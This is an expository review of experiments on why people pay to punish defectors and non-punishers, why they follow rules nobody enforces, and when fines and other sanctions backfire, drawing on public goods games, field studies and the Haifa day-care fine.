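Suppose four players meet once, never learn each other's names, and one of them defects. Nobody will pay to punish the defector if people respond only to incentives, but some will if people enforce norms for the norms' own sake. The view that incentives leave lasting motives also implies that some will pay. It suggests that societies will differ too, because people who grew up under different sanctions should have acquired different habits of punishing.

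Predictions about people who refuse to punish are less precise. Patient, selfish players will punish a non-punisher in a repeated game if their shared rule calls for it, but never in a one-off game. Someone committed to a norm might think that everyone must help enforce it, or only that everyone must contribute. In Henrich and Boyd's model, when conformity is too weak to keep people punishing defectors, they must also punish non-punishers. Kido and Takezawa's simulated groups needed only a minority who had strongly internalised the duty to punish.

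### Paying to punish strangers

In a 2002 experiment by Fehr and Gächter, students played a four-person public goods game for six rounds with punishment and six without. The groups changed after each round so that nobody met the same person twice, which made each round close to a one-off encounter. If a free rider contributed more after being fined, the benefit went to later group members and not to the punisher. Even so, more than four in five players punished at least once, and most of the punishment came from above-average contributors and fell on below-average ones. Contributions rose from round to round when players could punish and fell when they couldn't.

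Defenders of the incentive view can reply that people bring habits into the laboratory from ordinary life, where they usually meet again and a reputation for retaliating is useful. That may be true, but it changes the incentive view into the claim that incentives leave people with lasting motives. Players in repeated games also punish a low contribution at least as heavily in the last round as in earlier ones, which is hard to explain as an attempt to influence later behaviour.

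It is less clear whether these people are enforcing a norm. In the four-player game, a contributor who pays 2 tokens to take 6 from a lone defector upholds the norm, takes revenge and narrows the gap between them from 20 tokens to 16, so the punishment alone doesn't show which of these the contributor wanted.

*Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani, 2026) separated these motives using six one-off online games with 2,010 people in Britain and the United States. In five games, another player could end up with 20 pence of the participant's money, and in the sixth, with 20 pence of a third person's. The participant could then pay 10 pence to destroy some of that player's money, usually 30 pence. The starting sums varied, so theft left the thief with more money than the victim in some games and the same amount or less in others. In one game,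 a computer decided whether the theft took place. Someone who enforces a norm against stealing should punish every deliberate thief, while someone who cares about equality should punish only thieves who end up with more than their victims.

The most common pattern was never to punish, which 42 per cent of the British and 45 per cent of the American participants followed. About 1 per cent fitted the norm-enforcing pattern exactly, about 13 per cent fitted one of two patterns that respond to unequal payoffs, and 41 per cent fitted none of the nine listed patterns. An exact match over twelve decisions is a strict requirement. When Claessens and colleagues allowed for occasional slips, norm enforcement became one of the more likely patterns, though it was still less likely than egalitarian punishment and much less likely than never punishing.

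The incentive view's prediction for one-off interactions therefore fails, but many people may punish because they dislike unequal payoffs. The motive to punish is also often weak. Of those who never punished, 72 per cent agreed that they would have cut somebody's bonus if it had been free. In the norm-utility model, these people may put some weight on punishing but value it at less than 10 pence.

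### Punishing people who contributed

In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter reported on a public goods game they had run with students in sixteen cities. In places such as Boston and Copenhagen, players who could punish others mainly punished free riders. In others, including Athens and Muscat, they also spent a good deal on punishing people who had cooperated, which is called antisocial punishment. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from about 18 of 20 tokens in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation.

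Revenge probably explains much of it. In the usual design, players don't learn who punished them, but a free rider who has lost tokens can guess that it was a high contributor and retaliate in the next round. Even occasional revenge can deter punishment. If the defector in the four-player game picks one of the three punishers at random and takes 6 tokens from that player, each punisher expects to lose 2 tokens in addition to the 2 already spent. This doubles the expected cost of punishing to 4 tokens, so a player willing to spend up to 3 tokens out of duty will no longer punish.

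The differences between cities are consistent with institutions shaping how people punish. But the causation could also run the other way, since a population that punishes cooperators may struggle to build working institutions. Either way, the disposition to punish that Fehr and Gächter found in one Swiss city does not work the same way everywhere.

### Who suffers when punishers can be punished

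Agents in Axelrod's metanorms game punished anyone who let a defection pass. People with the same power have mostly not used it that way. In *Can second-order punishment deter perverse punishment?*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2006) let players in a public goods game see, without names, how much each of the others had spent on punishing high, average and low contributors, and then pay to punish each other on that basis. People who had punished above-average contributors received about three times as much of this second-order punishment as people who had punished below-average ones, according to Kamei and Putterman's *In Broad Daylight*. People who had punished nobody received the least.

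The players therefore enforced a rule against punishing the wrong person, rather than a rule requiring them to punish. The benefit was small. Punishment of high contributors declined, but punishment of low contributors also declined slightly, and contributions hardly changed.

Kamei and Putterman then ran their own experiment, in which 324 students played fifteen rounds in fixed groups of four. The return on contributions was the same as in the four-player game, and punishing again cost one token for every three removed. Versions of the experiment differed in what players learned about one another's punishing and in whether they could respond to it.

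In one version, players learned only who had punished them and could use a second punishment stage only to retaliate. They contributed an average of 10.3 tokens out of 20, compared with 14.5 when nobody knew who had punished whom. In another version, everyone saw who had punished whom in that round and earlier rounds, and could punish anyone in the second stage. Contributions averaged 18.3 tokens, compared with 14.0 in the matching version without a second stage.

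Kamei and Putterman found little sign that the higher figure came from punishing non-punishers. Some people who hadn't punished did lose tokens at the second stage, but mostly because they had contributed little and the others had waited to punish them for it. The pattern of revenge changed instead. With full information, only 5.6 per cent of punishments that a higher contributor gave a lower one provoked retaliation, and players hit back about fifteen times as hard, token for token, at someone who had punished them for contributing more. When they saw only their own punishers, they hit back rather less hard at antisocial punishers than at the others. Kamei and Putterman suspect that people learn which punishments their group regards as legitimate by seeing everyone's punishments.

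Fear of second-stage punishment probably doesn't explain why players punished free riders. A threat can work without anybody carrying it out, so the incentive account could still hold if nearly everyone had punished when they should. But 28 per cent of the players in the experiment as a whole never punished anyone at the first stage, and second-stage punishment for that omission was still too rare to detect.

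Bystanders behave differently, perhaps because they have no grievance of their own. Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025) recruited 516 people at universities in Newcastle, England, and Sonipat, India, for *Collective Sanction Enforcement*. Two players each held 40 points and chose whether to send 16 to the other. The experimenters tripled any points sent. Either one or three bystanders, each with 60 points, could pay 1 point to take 3 from either player. In some groups of three, the bystanders could then see what the others had done and punish one another at the same rate. Everyone played once, anonymously.

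Lone British bystanders punished a player who had exploited a cooperator 83 per cent of the time, and lone Indian bystanders did so 37 per cent of the time. When there were three bystanders, each British bystander punished less, but their combined punishment was still higher. This drop in individual punishment largely disappeared when bystanders could also punish one another, and many bystanders did punish a peer for leniency. Bystanders who had punished the exploiter more heavily than a peer went on to punish that peer in 55 per cent of British cases and 61 per cent of Indian cases.

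This is the best experimental evidence that people will punish non-punishers, but punishing cost them much less than it appears to. Each bystander made decisions for thirty situations without knowing which were real, and a computer had invented twenty-eight or twenty-nine of them. A decision to spend 4 points punishing a lenient peer therefore cost about a quarter of a point on average. These decisions are better evidence that bystanders think lenient peers deserve a penalty than that they would pay much to impose one.

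The table gives a player's average earnings in points when the other player cooperates, after the bystanders' punishments.

| Bystanders | Britain: cooperate | Britain: defect | India: cooperate | India: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 88 | 72 | 88 |
| One | 70.4 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 84.2 |
| Three | 68.0 | 66.0 | 66.9 | 67.7 |
| Three who can punish one another | 64.4 | 58.0 | 63.9 | 71.5 |

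Cooperating clearly earned more than defecting only in Britain, and only when bystanders could punish one another. Players in that condition didn't cooperate significantly more often, but they played a single round and so had no chance to learn that defection had become unprofitable. Cooperators lost points too, because bystanders in both countries sometimes punished them. Kamei and colleagues chose Britain and India because extended kin groups have historically mattered more in India, and an earlier theory links such groups to weaker punishment of wrongs done to strangers. The results agree with that theory but can't confirm it, because the two universities where the experiment was run differ in too many other ways.

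### Paying for punishment in advance

Under peer punishment, a group in which everyone contributes can't distinguish members who would punish defectors from second-order free riders, who contribute but would not punish, because there is no one to punish. Under pool punishment, members pay into a common punishment fund before they know whether anyone will defect. The group can therefore see immediately who hasn't paid and fine them as it fines defectors.

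This also stops the regress at the second step, because a single payment funds the fines for both defecting and not paying, so nobody can fund the first and leave the second to others.

In *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015) tested which system of punishment, if any, people would choose. In Vienna, 238 students in eighteen groups of 12 to 14 played fifty rounds of a "Mutual Aid" game. A player could give up 1 unit, which the experimenters tripled and shared among the other participants, so contributors got nothing back from their own contribution. Before each round, players chose whether to play without punishment, with peer punishment or with a shared punishment pool, or to stay out for a small fixed payment. Peer punishers paid half a unit for each defector they fined 1 unit. Pool members each paid half a unit in advance, and each such payment added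 1 unit to every offender's fine.

In nine groups the pool fined only people who withheld mutual aid. In the other nine it also fined people who gave aid but didn't pay into the pool, which created a much stronger incentive to pay. If twelve people join the pool game and eleven pay, the twelfth saves half a unit by not paying. That person loses nothing under the first rule but loses 11 units under the second.

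In the first round, players had similar preferences under both rules, and a majority chose peer punishment. Six of the nine groups with the strict rule settled on the pool, but none of those with the lenient rule did. By the last round, 63 per cent of players in the strict groups chose the pool, compared with 19 per cent in the lenient groups. Players who joined the lenient pool paid into it only 54 times out of 1,149. Over all fifty rounds, players contributed to mutual aid 88 per cent of the time in the strict groups and 49 per cent of the time in the lenient groups.

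Most players could have reached this result without any commitment to enforcement. They had fifteen seconds to choose, they saw what each strategy had just earned, and 71 per cent of their switches were to a strategy that was earning more. Zhang and colleagues classified 79 per cent of the players as nearly always copying a successful strategy or keeping one. This is good evidence that self-interest can sustain punishment once an institution makes shirking visible and expensive.

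But this doesn't show that peer punishment is useless. In the strict groups, only 9 per cent of decisions in the peer game were to punish, yet free riding there stayed at 16 per cent. The few punishers bore the cost of deterring free riders, earning an average of 3.8 units a round, while contributors who did not punish earned 4.8. Average earnings in the peer game and the strict pool were almost identical, because the pool's members kept paying its running costs even when there was nobody to punish.

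Fining people who do not punish seems to strengthen pool punishment much more than peer punishment. When Arne Traulsen, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski let players do this in a 2012 study, it made little difference to peer punishment but greatly increased support for pool punishment.

### Voting for a stricter authority

People who rarely punish second-order free riders themselves may still support an authority that does. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues tested this in *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, with 125 students in Kiel who played in groups of five. Players could contribute €0.50 to a pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 3.1. They could also pay a tax to maintain an authority, which existed in any round when at least one player paid. A lenient authority fined defectors €1, and a strict one also fined tax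 evaders €1.

The players first tried both a strict and a lenient authority. Under the strict one, 96.5 per cent of players cooperated and average earnings were €0.86 a round. Under the lenient one, 61.4 per cent cooperated and average earnings were €0.63. Some groups then chose between the two. In ten groups, each player could move between a strict and a lenient community every round. In fifteen others, the players voted once, and the majority's choice bound everybody for the remaining fifteen rounds.

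Twelve of the fifteen voting groups chose the strict authority. Among the ten groups whose members could move, eight began with a majority for the lenient one, although all ten had earned more under the strict one. Four of the eight later switched to the strict one, but earnings over the fifteen rounds still averaged only €0.64, compared with €0.86 in the voting groups. Questionnaires suggest that the people who could move hoped everyone would play fair without an authority, which usually didn't happen.

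Self-interest is enough to explain the vote. Under the strict authority, full cooperation earns each of the five taxpayers €1.05 a round, and each owes €0.15 in tax, which leaves €0.90. Hilbe and colleagues calculate that selfish players under the lenient authority would average €0.73. A selfish voter who foresees this prefers to be taxed along with everyone else. Voting is free, unlike peer punishment, and it binds the other four players, which a decision to move does not.

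In both experiments, though, a computer collected the fines. It always fined the right people, and nobody could bribe it or retaliate against it. Zhang and colleagues left out corruption and revenge so that they could compare idealised versions of each system. The results therefore explain why people would fund and vote for an honest enforcer, but they do not answer Basu's question of what keeps the enforcer honest.

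### When one punisher is enough

Under Hilbe and colleagues' lenient authority, a single taxpayer can protect the whole group. Sociologists call this a volunteer's dilemma, in which one person's action is enough but each would rather someone else took it. Punishment is sometimes a volunteer's dilemma too, such as when one complaint is enough to stop a passenger smoking on a train.

Suppose a thief has taken 8 tokens from each of three people, and any of them can pay 2 tokens to get everybody's tokens back. A selfish person will pay if nobody else is going to, because doing so gains them 6 tokens, but will wait if somebody else is going to pay. When the three can't tell who will pay, there is an equilibrium in which each pays with probability one half. Someone who waits then has a 75 per cent chance of recovering their 8 tokens, which is worth 6 on average, the same as paying. At least one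 of the three pays about 88 per cent of the time.

With ten victims instead of three, the same calculation gives each about a 14 per cent probability of punishing, and the chance that anybody does so falls to about 79 per cent. More potential punishers make punishment less likely because each relies more on the others. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, found that when everyone faced the same costs, individuals were less willing to punish in larger groups. When one member could punish at a lower cost, groups left the punishing to that member without discussing it.

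The strongest member of such a group punishes, even without a taste for punishing, because the recovered money is worth more than the cost, and the others wait because they expect this. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2013) concluded from an earlier experiment that peer punishment can be explained without such a taste, and that centralised enforcement can develop from quite arbitrary differences between people.

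Incentives explain punishment only if the punisher gets something in return. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* describes an experiment in which one of four people could steal half of what the other three had. Any victim could pay to restore everyone's money, and in the last fifteen of thirty rounds this also penalized the thief. The experimenters re-formed the groups after every round. Players left the punishing to the strongest member, who acted even when it meant a net loss. Incentives can explain why the others relied on the strongest member, but not why that member accepted a loss among strangers.

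The volunteer's dilemma also applies to only some offences. In the four-player game, defection becomes unprofitable only when three players punish the defector, and none of them recovers the contribution the defector withheld.

### Punishment outside the laboratory

In 2012 the philosopher Francesco Guala argued that economists had concluded too much from experiments like these. He accepted that many people in laboratories will pay to punish, and that the games measure a real psychological tendency, but he denied that this tendency sustains cooperation outside the laboratory. In the small egalitarian societies that anthropologists have studied, he found no evidence that people enforce cooperation by individually punishing others at a loss to themselves. Instead they gossip, ridicule, avoid the offender or move away. When sterner measures are necessary, people usually act through institutions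 that coordinate the punishers and reduce the burden on each of them.

Herbert Gintis and Ernst Fehr replied that people rarely punish at a loss to themselves because their readiness to punish deters cheating. Few people cheat if everyone expects cheats to suffer, so an anthropologist who stays for a year sees hardly any punishment. They added that a coordinated sanction still needs willing participants. Another respondent, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, described how hunter-gatherers have executed dangerous members of their own groups. He argued that people who stay out of a punishment may have held back because of their ties to the offender, and that observers shouldn't automatically count them as free riders.

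Gintis and Fehr are right that the rarity of punishment proves little on its own, but that means it can't support their view either. A group with a strong taste for punishing and a group whose members cooperate because they expect to meet again could both be peaceful for years. How people respond when someone breaks a norm in front of them is more useful evidence.

Field experiments in cities have tested whether people punish strangers who violate norms, for example by having actors drop litter. Loukas Balafoutas, Nikos Nikiforakis and Bettina Rockenbach reported in 2014 that some bystanders confronted the violator and some later refused to help that person. Bystanders confronted less when they had the chance to withhold help. This supports Guala's point that people prefer sanctions that take little effort or risk, and it resembles the refusals to help in Panchanathan and Boyd's model. Fear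 of retaliation also deters people from confronting strangers, and strangers have less reason than neighbours to care whether the offender reforms.

The Turkana of northern Kenya are a much harder case for Guala. They number about a million, have no central authority to organise their wars, and periodically gather a few hundred men to raid neighbouring peoples for cattle. Each man who goes has about a 1 per cent chance of being killed, and the benefits of a successful raid don't depend on any one man's courage. There are no police to punish cowards, but men of a coward's own age group may beat and fine him.

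In *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, Mathew asked Turkana adults about imaginary warriors who had seen a comrade behave like a coward. Between 60 and 70 people judged each version of the story, saying among other things whether the warrior had done wrong and whether they would criticise him, punish him or refuse to help him. They disapproved far more of a warrior who let the coward off than of one who punished him properly, and even more of one who punished too harshly or punished an innocent man. A separate group of 38 condemned retaliation against a deserved punishment more than retaliation against an undeserved one.

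The Turkana also tended to think it wrong to punish a coward alone, without consulting others, or from outside the group responsible. Punishing together reduces each person's risk, as Guala would expect, but the Turkana also thought it necessary for the punishment to be legitimate. Under their rules, much of what people do in a standard laboratory game would be wrong, because each player decides privately how much to take from whom. Mathew suggests that antisocial punishment is common in laboratories because the participants come from societies where the state does the punishing and the informal rules about it have decayed.

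However, nobody reported a case in which the Turkana had punished someone for failing to punish. Mathew offers two explanations. Clear cases may be rare, because a man can usually say that he saw nothing or that others were dealing with it. And since joining a punishment is much less dangerous than fighting, a colder welcome or a lost favour may be enough to make people take part. Both explanations are plausible, but respondents give up nothing by disapproving of an imaginary warrior, so the vignettes can't show how much anyone would give up to correct a real one.

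### Which predictions survived

The prediction that nobody will pay to punish in a one-off encounter has failed in every form tested. Incentives are better at explaining how groups organise punishment. People funded a pool when not paying was expensive, voted for taxes that applied to everybody, left the work to whoever could do it most cheaply, and chose the least risky sanction in the street.

Norm-following remains one motive for punishing, but probably not the most common. A large minority of people never pay to punish anyone, and those who do are often responding to unequal payoffs or to being harmed themselves. The evidence also supports the earlier suspicion that the weight people put on contributing is separate from the weight they put on punishing. Many contributors leave the punishing to others, and their fellow players seldom pay to punish them for it.

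The view that incentives leave lasting motives fits the differences between Boston and Athens, and between Newcastle and Sonipat, better than its rivals do, though none of these studies traced anyone's habits back to the sanctions they grew up with. Its least supported prediction is that people will punish non-punishers. Individuals mostly just express disapproval, though institutions fine non-punishers and people will vote for such fines. Disapproval may still be enough to get people to join in punishing when they give up little by doing so. In the four-player game, a contributor saves only 2 tokens by leaving the punishment to others, and a few days of coldness from the other two contributors could easily outweigh that saving.

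## Do people obey when nothing enforces the rule, and what do sanctions add?

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's pointless rule about waiting at traffic lights can test whether people obey when neither fear nor sympathy gives them a reason to. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) simplified the task in *Why people follow rules* and used it in a series of experiments with 14,034 participants, most of them Americans working on an online platform.

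### A red light on a screen

Each participant moved a circle across a screen to a traffic light and then over a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money, worth $1, and lost one unit every second. The light turned green after 12 seconds. According to the instructions, the rule was to wait for green, but participants would earn the most by crossing as fast as possible. Those who ignored the light usually earned $0.85, and those who waited earned $0.35. Ignoring the light harmed nobody and carried no penalty, and the experimenters could not identify the participants.

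Gächter and colleagues consider four reasons people might obey a rule. One is intrinsic respect for the rule, which means following it regardless of the consequences or what others do or think. Another is an extrinsic incentive, such as a fine. People may also respond to social expectations, meaning their beliefs about how many others obey and how many disapprove of those who don't. Finally, they may have social preferences, which make them care about harm to others. In the basic task, people gain by breaking the rule and harm nobody by doing so, so only respect for the rule and social expectations can explain why anyone waits.

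When participants went straight from the instructions to the task, 70 per cent waited at the red light. When they first had to answer two questions about what each choice would earn, 58 per cent waited. Some people in the first group had probably not noticed how much waiting would cost them, so the lower figure is better evidence of people knowingly giving up money to obey. In a version without a traffic light, where the rule was to stay in a grey area until a cross disappeared, 60 per cent obeyed, so the habit of stopping at red lights can't account for much of the result.

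Other samples gave similar results. The rate was 60 per cent among students in a Nottingham laboratory, 53 per cent among 10- to 20-year-olds in Berlin, 58 per cent among Americans on a different online platform and 55 per cent among Swedes.

The supplement to *Why people follow rules* reports one exception, a 2021 sample in which only 25 per cent of 381 new participants obeyed. The researchers attribute this to bad data, since 60 per cent of the participants had suspicious internet addresses and 40 per cent said they had done a similar task before. That is plausible, but those who said they had done a similar task obeyed about half as often as newcomers (15 against 32 per cent), which would also be expected if experience had taught them that jumping the light goes unpunished. Repetition alone doesn't seem to reduce obedience, because people in the main study who did the task three times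 in a row by themselves obeyed more on the second and third attempts than on the first.

### Whether the motive is respect

To separate respect from social expectations, the experimenters asked other participants what they would do in five situations. For some participants, the situations differed in how many other people obeyed the rule, and for others, in how many disapproved of violations. Both ranged from almost nobody to almost everybody. One of the five situations matched the true figure, and participants were paid according to their answer for that situation.

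On average, obedience rose from 36 to 60 per cent as more of the others obeyed, and from 40 to 60 per cent as more people disapproved of violations. About 30 per cent of participants were conditional followers. Another 23 per cent obeyed regardless of how many others did, and 22 per cent obeyed regardless of how many disapproved. Gächter and colleagues use these unconditional followers to measure intrinsic respect for rules.

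Random answers explain very little of this. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the five situations would obey in all of them only once in 32 times. Up to 22 per cent of participants gave answers that didn't rise steadily with the number of others, but even if all of them were guessing, that would add only about one percentage point to the unconditional group. However, a participant who ticked "obey" five times without reading would also look like someone with unconditional respect for rules.

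A more serious weakness is that the method identifies respect for the rule by elimination, so it counts everyone who obeys steadily, whatever their reason. When the experimenters later added a charity and a heavy penalty to the task, the share of people who obeyed in all five situations rose from 26 to 57 per cent, and the increase can't all have come from respect for the rule. The original 26 per cent may also include people with another steady motive that wasn't measured. Some may have thought 50 cents too little to bother about, and others may have wanted to please the researchers.

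No participant answered both sets of questions, either. Someone who obeys however few others do might stop if nobody disapproved of violations. Gächter and colleagues call their 22 to 23 per cent a lower bound on respect for rules, which is reasonable if conditional followers also respect them. But it is an upper bound on the share of people who would obey regardless of both what others do and what they think, and the true share could be much lower.

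One objection is that participants were only doing what the experimenter wanted, since the experimenter stated the rule. Gächter and colleagues reply that this is what they set out to study, because every rule demands something of people. Their reply is more convincing for laws and orders, which come from an authority, than for the norms that sustain cooperation, which members of a group expect one another to follow. Still, people quickly came to see this arbitrary rule as something like a norm. When 99 onlookers rated the choices using Krupka and Weber's method, about 90 per cent judged jumping the light socially inappropriate.

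### One rule-breaker is enough

In another experiment, participants did the task alone and then repeated it, either alone again or while watching the recorded moves of one to six earlier participants. Of those who repeated it alone, 77 per cent waited the second time. Seeing only people who waited made little difference. A single rule-breaker in a group of two or more lowered obedience by about 8 percentage points. Even when all six jumped the light, 55 per cent of participants still waited.

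Across all the groups, obedience fell by 0.19 points for each percentage point of rule-breakers. At that rate, one rule-breaker in six should lower obedience by about 3 points, so the first violation lowers it more than its share of the group would suggest. The researchers estimate that people who had seen only rule-breakers were also about 12 points more likely to break the rule when they later did the task alone. Ratings from another 490 people suggest that this is because seeing others jump the light makes jumping it seem less inappropriate, though waiting seems as appropriate as before.

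Patient people obey more in the traffic-light task, which makes it partly a test of patience. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025) therefore designed a task without waiting for *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following*, a preregistered study of 7,033 Americans. Each participant chose between two branches of a Y-shaped path, one paying $1 and the other $0.50, and the rule was to take the one that paid less. Before choosing, they watched seven earlier participants. 60.2 per cent obeyed when all seven had obeyed, and 54.5 per cent obeyed when one had broken the rule.

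The experimenters also divided people into two groups by whether they saw a well-known photograph of a dress as blue and black or as white and gold. If a violation matters because it shows what one's own group expects, a rule-breaker from the other group should reduce obedience less. One rule-breaker among seven earlier participants lowered obedience by 8 points when all seven came from the participant's own group, and by 5.6 points when all seven came from the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, but with about 700 people in each condition, the true difference could be as large as 9 or 10 points.

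In a pilot, people favoured their own dress group with money about as much as Democrats and Republicans favoured theirs, so the division was not too trivial to matter. But people's identities don't depend on which branch of a Y they take, and real political divisions may affect obedience in other ways. Feldhaus, Reinhardt and Sutter (2024) report in *Trump Ante Portas* that political polarisation undermines rule-following.

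If one visible violation leads several other people to break a rule, a sanction that prevents it deters the person it threatens and also keeps conditional followers, who obey as long as others do, from seeing a reason to stop.

### Adding a victim and a penalty

Gächter and colleagues next added reasons to obey the traffic light, with about 500 new participants at each step. They began with a $1 donation to the Red Cross, which participants cancelled if they jumped the light. They then added a 10 per cent chance that a computer would inspect the participant's choice and take everything a rule-breaker had earned in the task, and finally raised that chance to 90 per cent. Separate groups answered the questions about the five situations.

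| Reasons to wait | Waited | Would wait in all five situations |
|---|---|---|
| The rule and others' expectations | 55% | 26% |
| The same, plus $1 for charity | 61% | 39% |
| The same, plus a 10% chance of losing all earnings | 62% | 41% |
| The same, but with a 90% chance | 78% | 57% |

The donation raised obedience by 7 percentage points, a small effect given that the charity lost twice as much as the rule-breaker gained. Of the people who would otherwise have jumped the light, only about one in seven waited for the charity's sake. With samples of this size, the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 13 points.

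The penalties affected people much as a calculation of self-interest would predict. A person who jumps the light earns 85 cents if the computer doesn't inspect them and nothing if it does. With a 10 per cent chance of inspection they can expect 76.5 cents, far more than the 35 cents for waiting. With a 90 per cent chance they can expect only 8.5 cents. Waiting becomes the better choice once the chance exceeds about 59 per cent. The 10 per cent chance changed obedience by less than a percentage point, and the 90 per cent chance raised it by 16 points.

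Self-interest explains these changes much better than it explains how many people obeyed. Under the weaker penalty, 62 per cent waited although they would have earned more by jumping. Under the stronger one, 22 per cent jumped although they would have earned more on average by waiting. Some of them may have been gambling, and others may have expected everyone else to break the rule.

The 10 per cent penalty also tests whether a weak sanction damages the motive to obey. It was too small to make waiting worthwhile, so if it had weakened people's respect for the rule, obedience should have fallen. It did not fall, though the experiment could easily have missed a change of 5 points in either direction. A computer carried out the inspections, and people might react differently to a penalty that someone has chosen to impose.

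### The day-care fine

Economists call it crowding out when a payment or fine weakens a non-monetary motive, and crowding in when it strengthens one. The best-known case is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a twenty-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa. The centres closed at four, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least 10 minutes late. They dropped the fine twelve weeks later without explanation.

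| Late collections per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the centres that introduced the fine, and it stayed high. These centres had about 34 children each, so late collections rose from about 5 per cent of the total to about 11 per cent. Most parents still came on time on most days.

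One explanation is that parents had been punctual out of consideration for the teachers, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini point out that this assumes parents see a fine as a price, and believe they should accept free help with restraint but may buy as much as they like of anything with a price. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, it must also assume that parents kept treating the teacher's time as a commodity.

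Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which all the parents are selfish. The contract did not specify a penalty for lateness, so parents may have feared something serious, such as the centre expelling their child. When the owner introduced a small fine, they could infer that he would do nothing worse.

Suppose a parent values coming late at 15 shekels, thinks it carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of expulsion, and considers expulsion as bad as losing 2,000 shekels. The expected loss is 20 shekels, so the parent comes on time. Once the centre announces the fine, the parent stops worrying about expulsion and comes late, paying 10 shekels for something worth 15. When the fine ends, the parent still isn't worried about expulsion and keeps coming late, now for free.

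Gneezy and Rustichini say they cannot refute either explanation. Their study is equally consistent with fines destroying parents' moral motives and with parents never having had any, though people often cite it as evidence of the first.

In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment and recorded how often each family was late. Lateness rose again during the fine and rose further after it ended, most of all among families who had already been late most often. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the fine corrupted conscientious parents, though their lateness may have risen less because they had less use for the extra time. By contrast, in online surveys that describe the situation, people say that a fine would make them more punctual and that they would return to their old habits when it ended. But people may not know how they would react to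 a real fine.

### A fine that reduced lateness

Fines had more success in Asnières-sur-Seine, a suburb of Paris. In January 2013 the town began fining parents who collected their children late from its 32 after-school centres. Late collections fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013 (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014, *La construction d’une sanction*).

The town had consulted parents when designing the fine, and justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff rather than the money lateness cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude children in extreme cases. Deschamps and Pénin think these features protected the parents' sense of duty and may have strengthened it. They believe most parents already thought it wrong to be late, since fewer than 1 per cent of collections were late before the fine.

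Their explanation is plausible, but selfish parents would also have become more punctual. A long delay cost more than a short one, and parents knew that the town could do something worse than fine them. The parents in Haifa may have stopped believing that they faced anything worse than a fine. The town made all these changes at once and left no centres without the fine for comparison. The case therefore shows that a fine for lateness can work, but not whether the consultation or the threat of exclusion made it work.

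### A price, news or a sign of distrust

If people read a fine as a price, a small fine can reduce contributions. In the norm-utility model, a player who gives the norm a weight of 0.7 contributes everything, because each token contributed costs only 0.6. Suppose a fine of 0.1 for each token withheld halves that weight to 0.35. The fine and the norm together now come to 0.45, so the player stops contributing. Restoring contributions would take a fine of at least 0.25, and if the group later abolished the fine, the player would still contribute nothing.

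Gneezy and Rustichini found a similar pattern with rewards. They paid everyone a flat fee for answering 50 questions from an IQ test, and offered some people a bonus for each correct answer. Those offered a tenth of a shekel did worst, behind even those offered no bonus. Such a small bonus may have led them to see the test as a badly paid job rather than an obligation to the experimenters.

A conditional follower may also take a new fine as a sign that many others have been breaking the rule. In 2013 Roberto Galbiati, Karl Schlag and Joël van der Weele tested this with a game in which players' earnings depended on the lowest effort any player made. Sometimes the experimenters introduced a sanction for low effort, and sometimes a participant who had seen the players' earlier efforts chose to introduce it. Cooperative players took the participant's choice as bad news about the others, and this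 cancelled the sanction's effect on the cooperative players.

But punishment can also convey good news, as in the indirect effect that Shinada and Yamagishi found. The same fine could therefore weaken or strengthen the motive, depending on whether people think more about why the authority introduced it or what it will achieve.

People may also take a sanction as a sign of distrust. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld studied this in 2006 with a two-player game. The agent had 120 points and decided how many to give up, and the principal received double that number. Beforehand, the principal could either require a minimum or leave the agent free. When the possible minimum was 10 points, agents gave an average of 17.5 points if the principal imposed it and 23 if the principal didn't, so the principal earned 46 points by trusting the agent instead of 35. Agents gave more when the experimenters, rather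 than the principal, imposed the same minimum, which suggests that they resented the principal's decision more than the restriction.

Falk and Kosfeld's result has not held up well as a general warning against control. In 2012 Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated two versions of the experiment with 476 students in four separate samples. Control still reduced some people's generosity, but usually not enough to make control a bad choice for the principal.

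These readings of a fine call for different remedies. If people treat it as a price, the authority can raise it. If they take it as a sign that others disobey, the authority can publish evidence that most people obey. If they resent the distrust, it may help to let them vote on the fine or take part in designing it, as parents did in Asnières. The Haifa studies can't distinguish between these readings, because the centres announced only one fine, at one level, and told parents only that some of them had been coming late.

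### How often sanctions backfire

In 2012, Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed fifty experiments on incentives and social motives. They found that incentives sometimes weakened social motives (crowding out) and, less often, strengthened them (crowding in). Crowding out can make an incentive counterproductive, but more commonly the incentive still works and achieves less than it would if people had been selfish to begin with. They also argue that a well-designed fine can strengthen social motives.

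In cooperation games, sanctions usually help while they are in force. Daniel Balliet, Laetitia Mulder and Paul Van Lange combined 187 estimates in a 2011 meta-analysis and found that rewards and punishments both increased cooperation, on average by a moderate amount. However, most of these experiments lasted less than a day, and many involved peer punishment rather than a fine from an authority.

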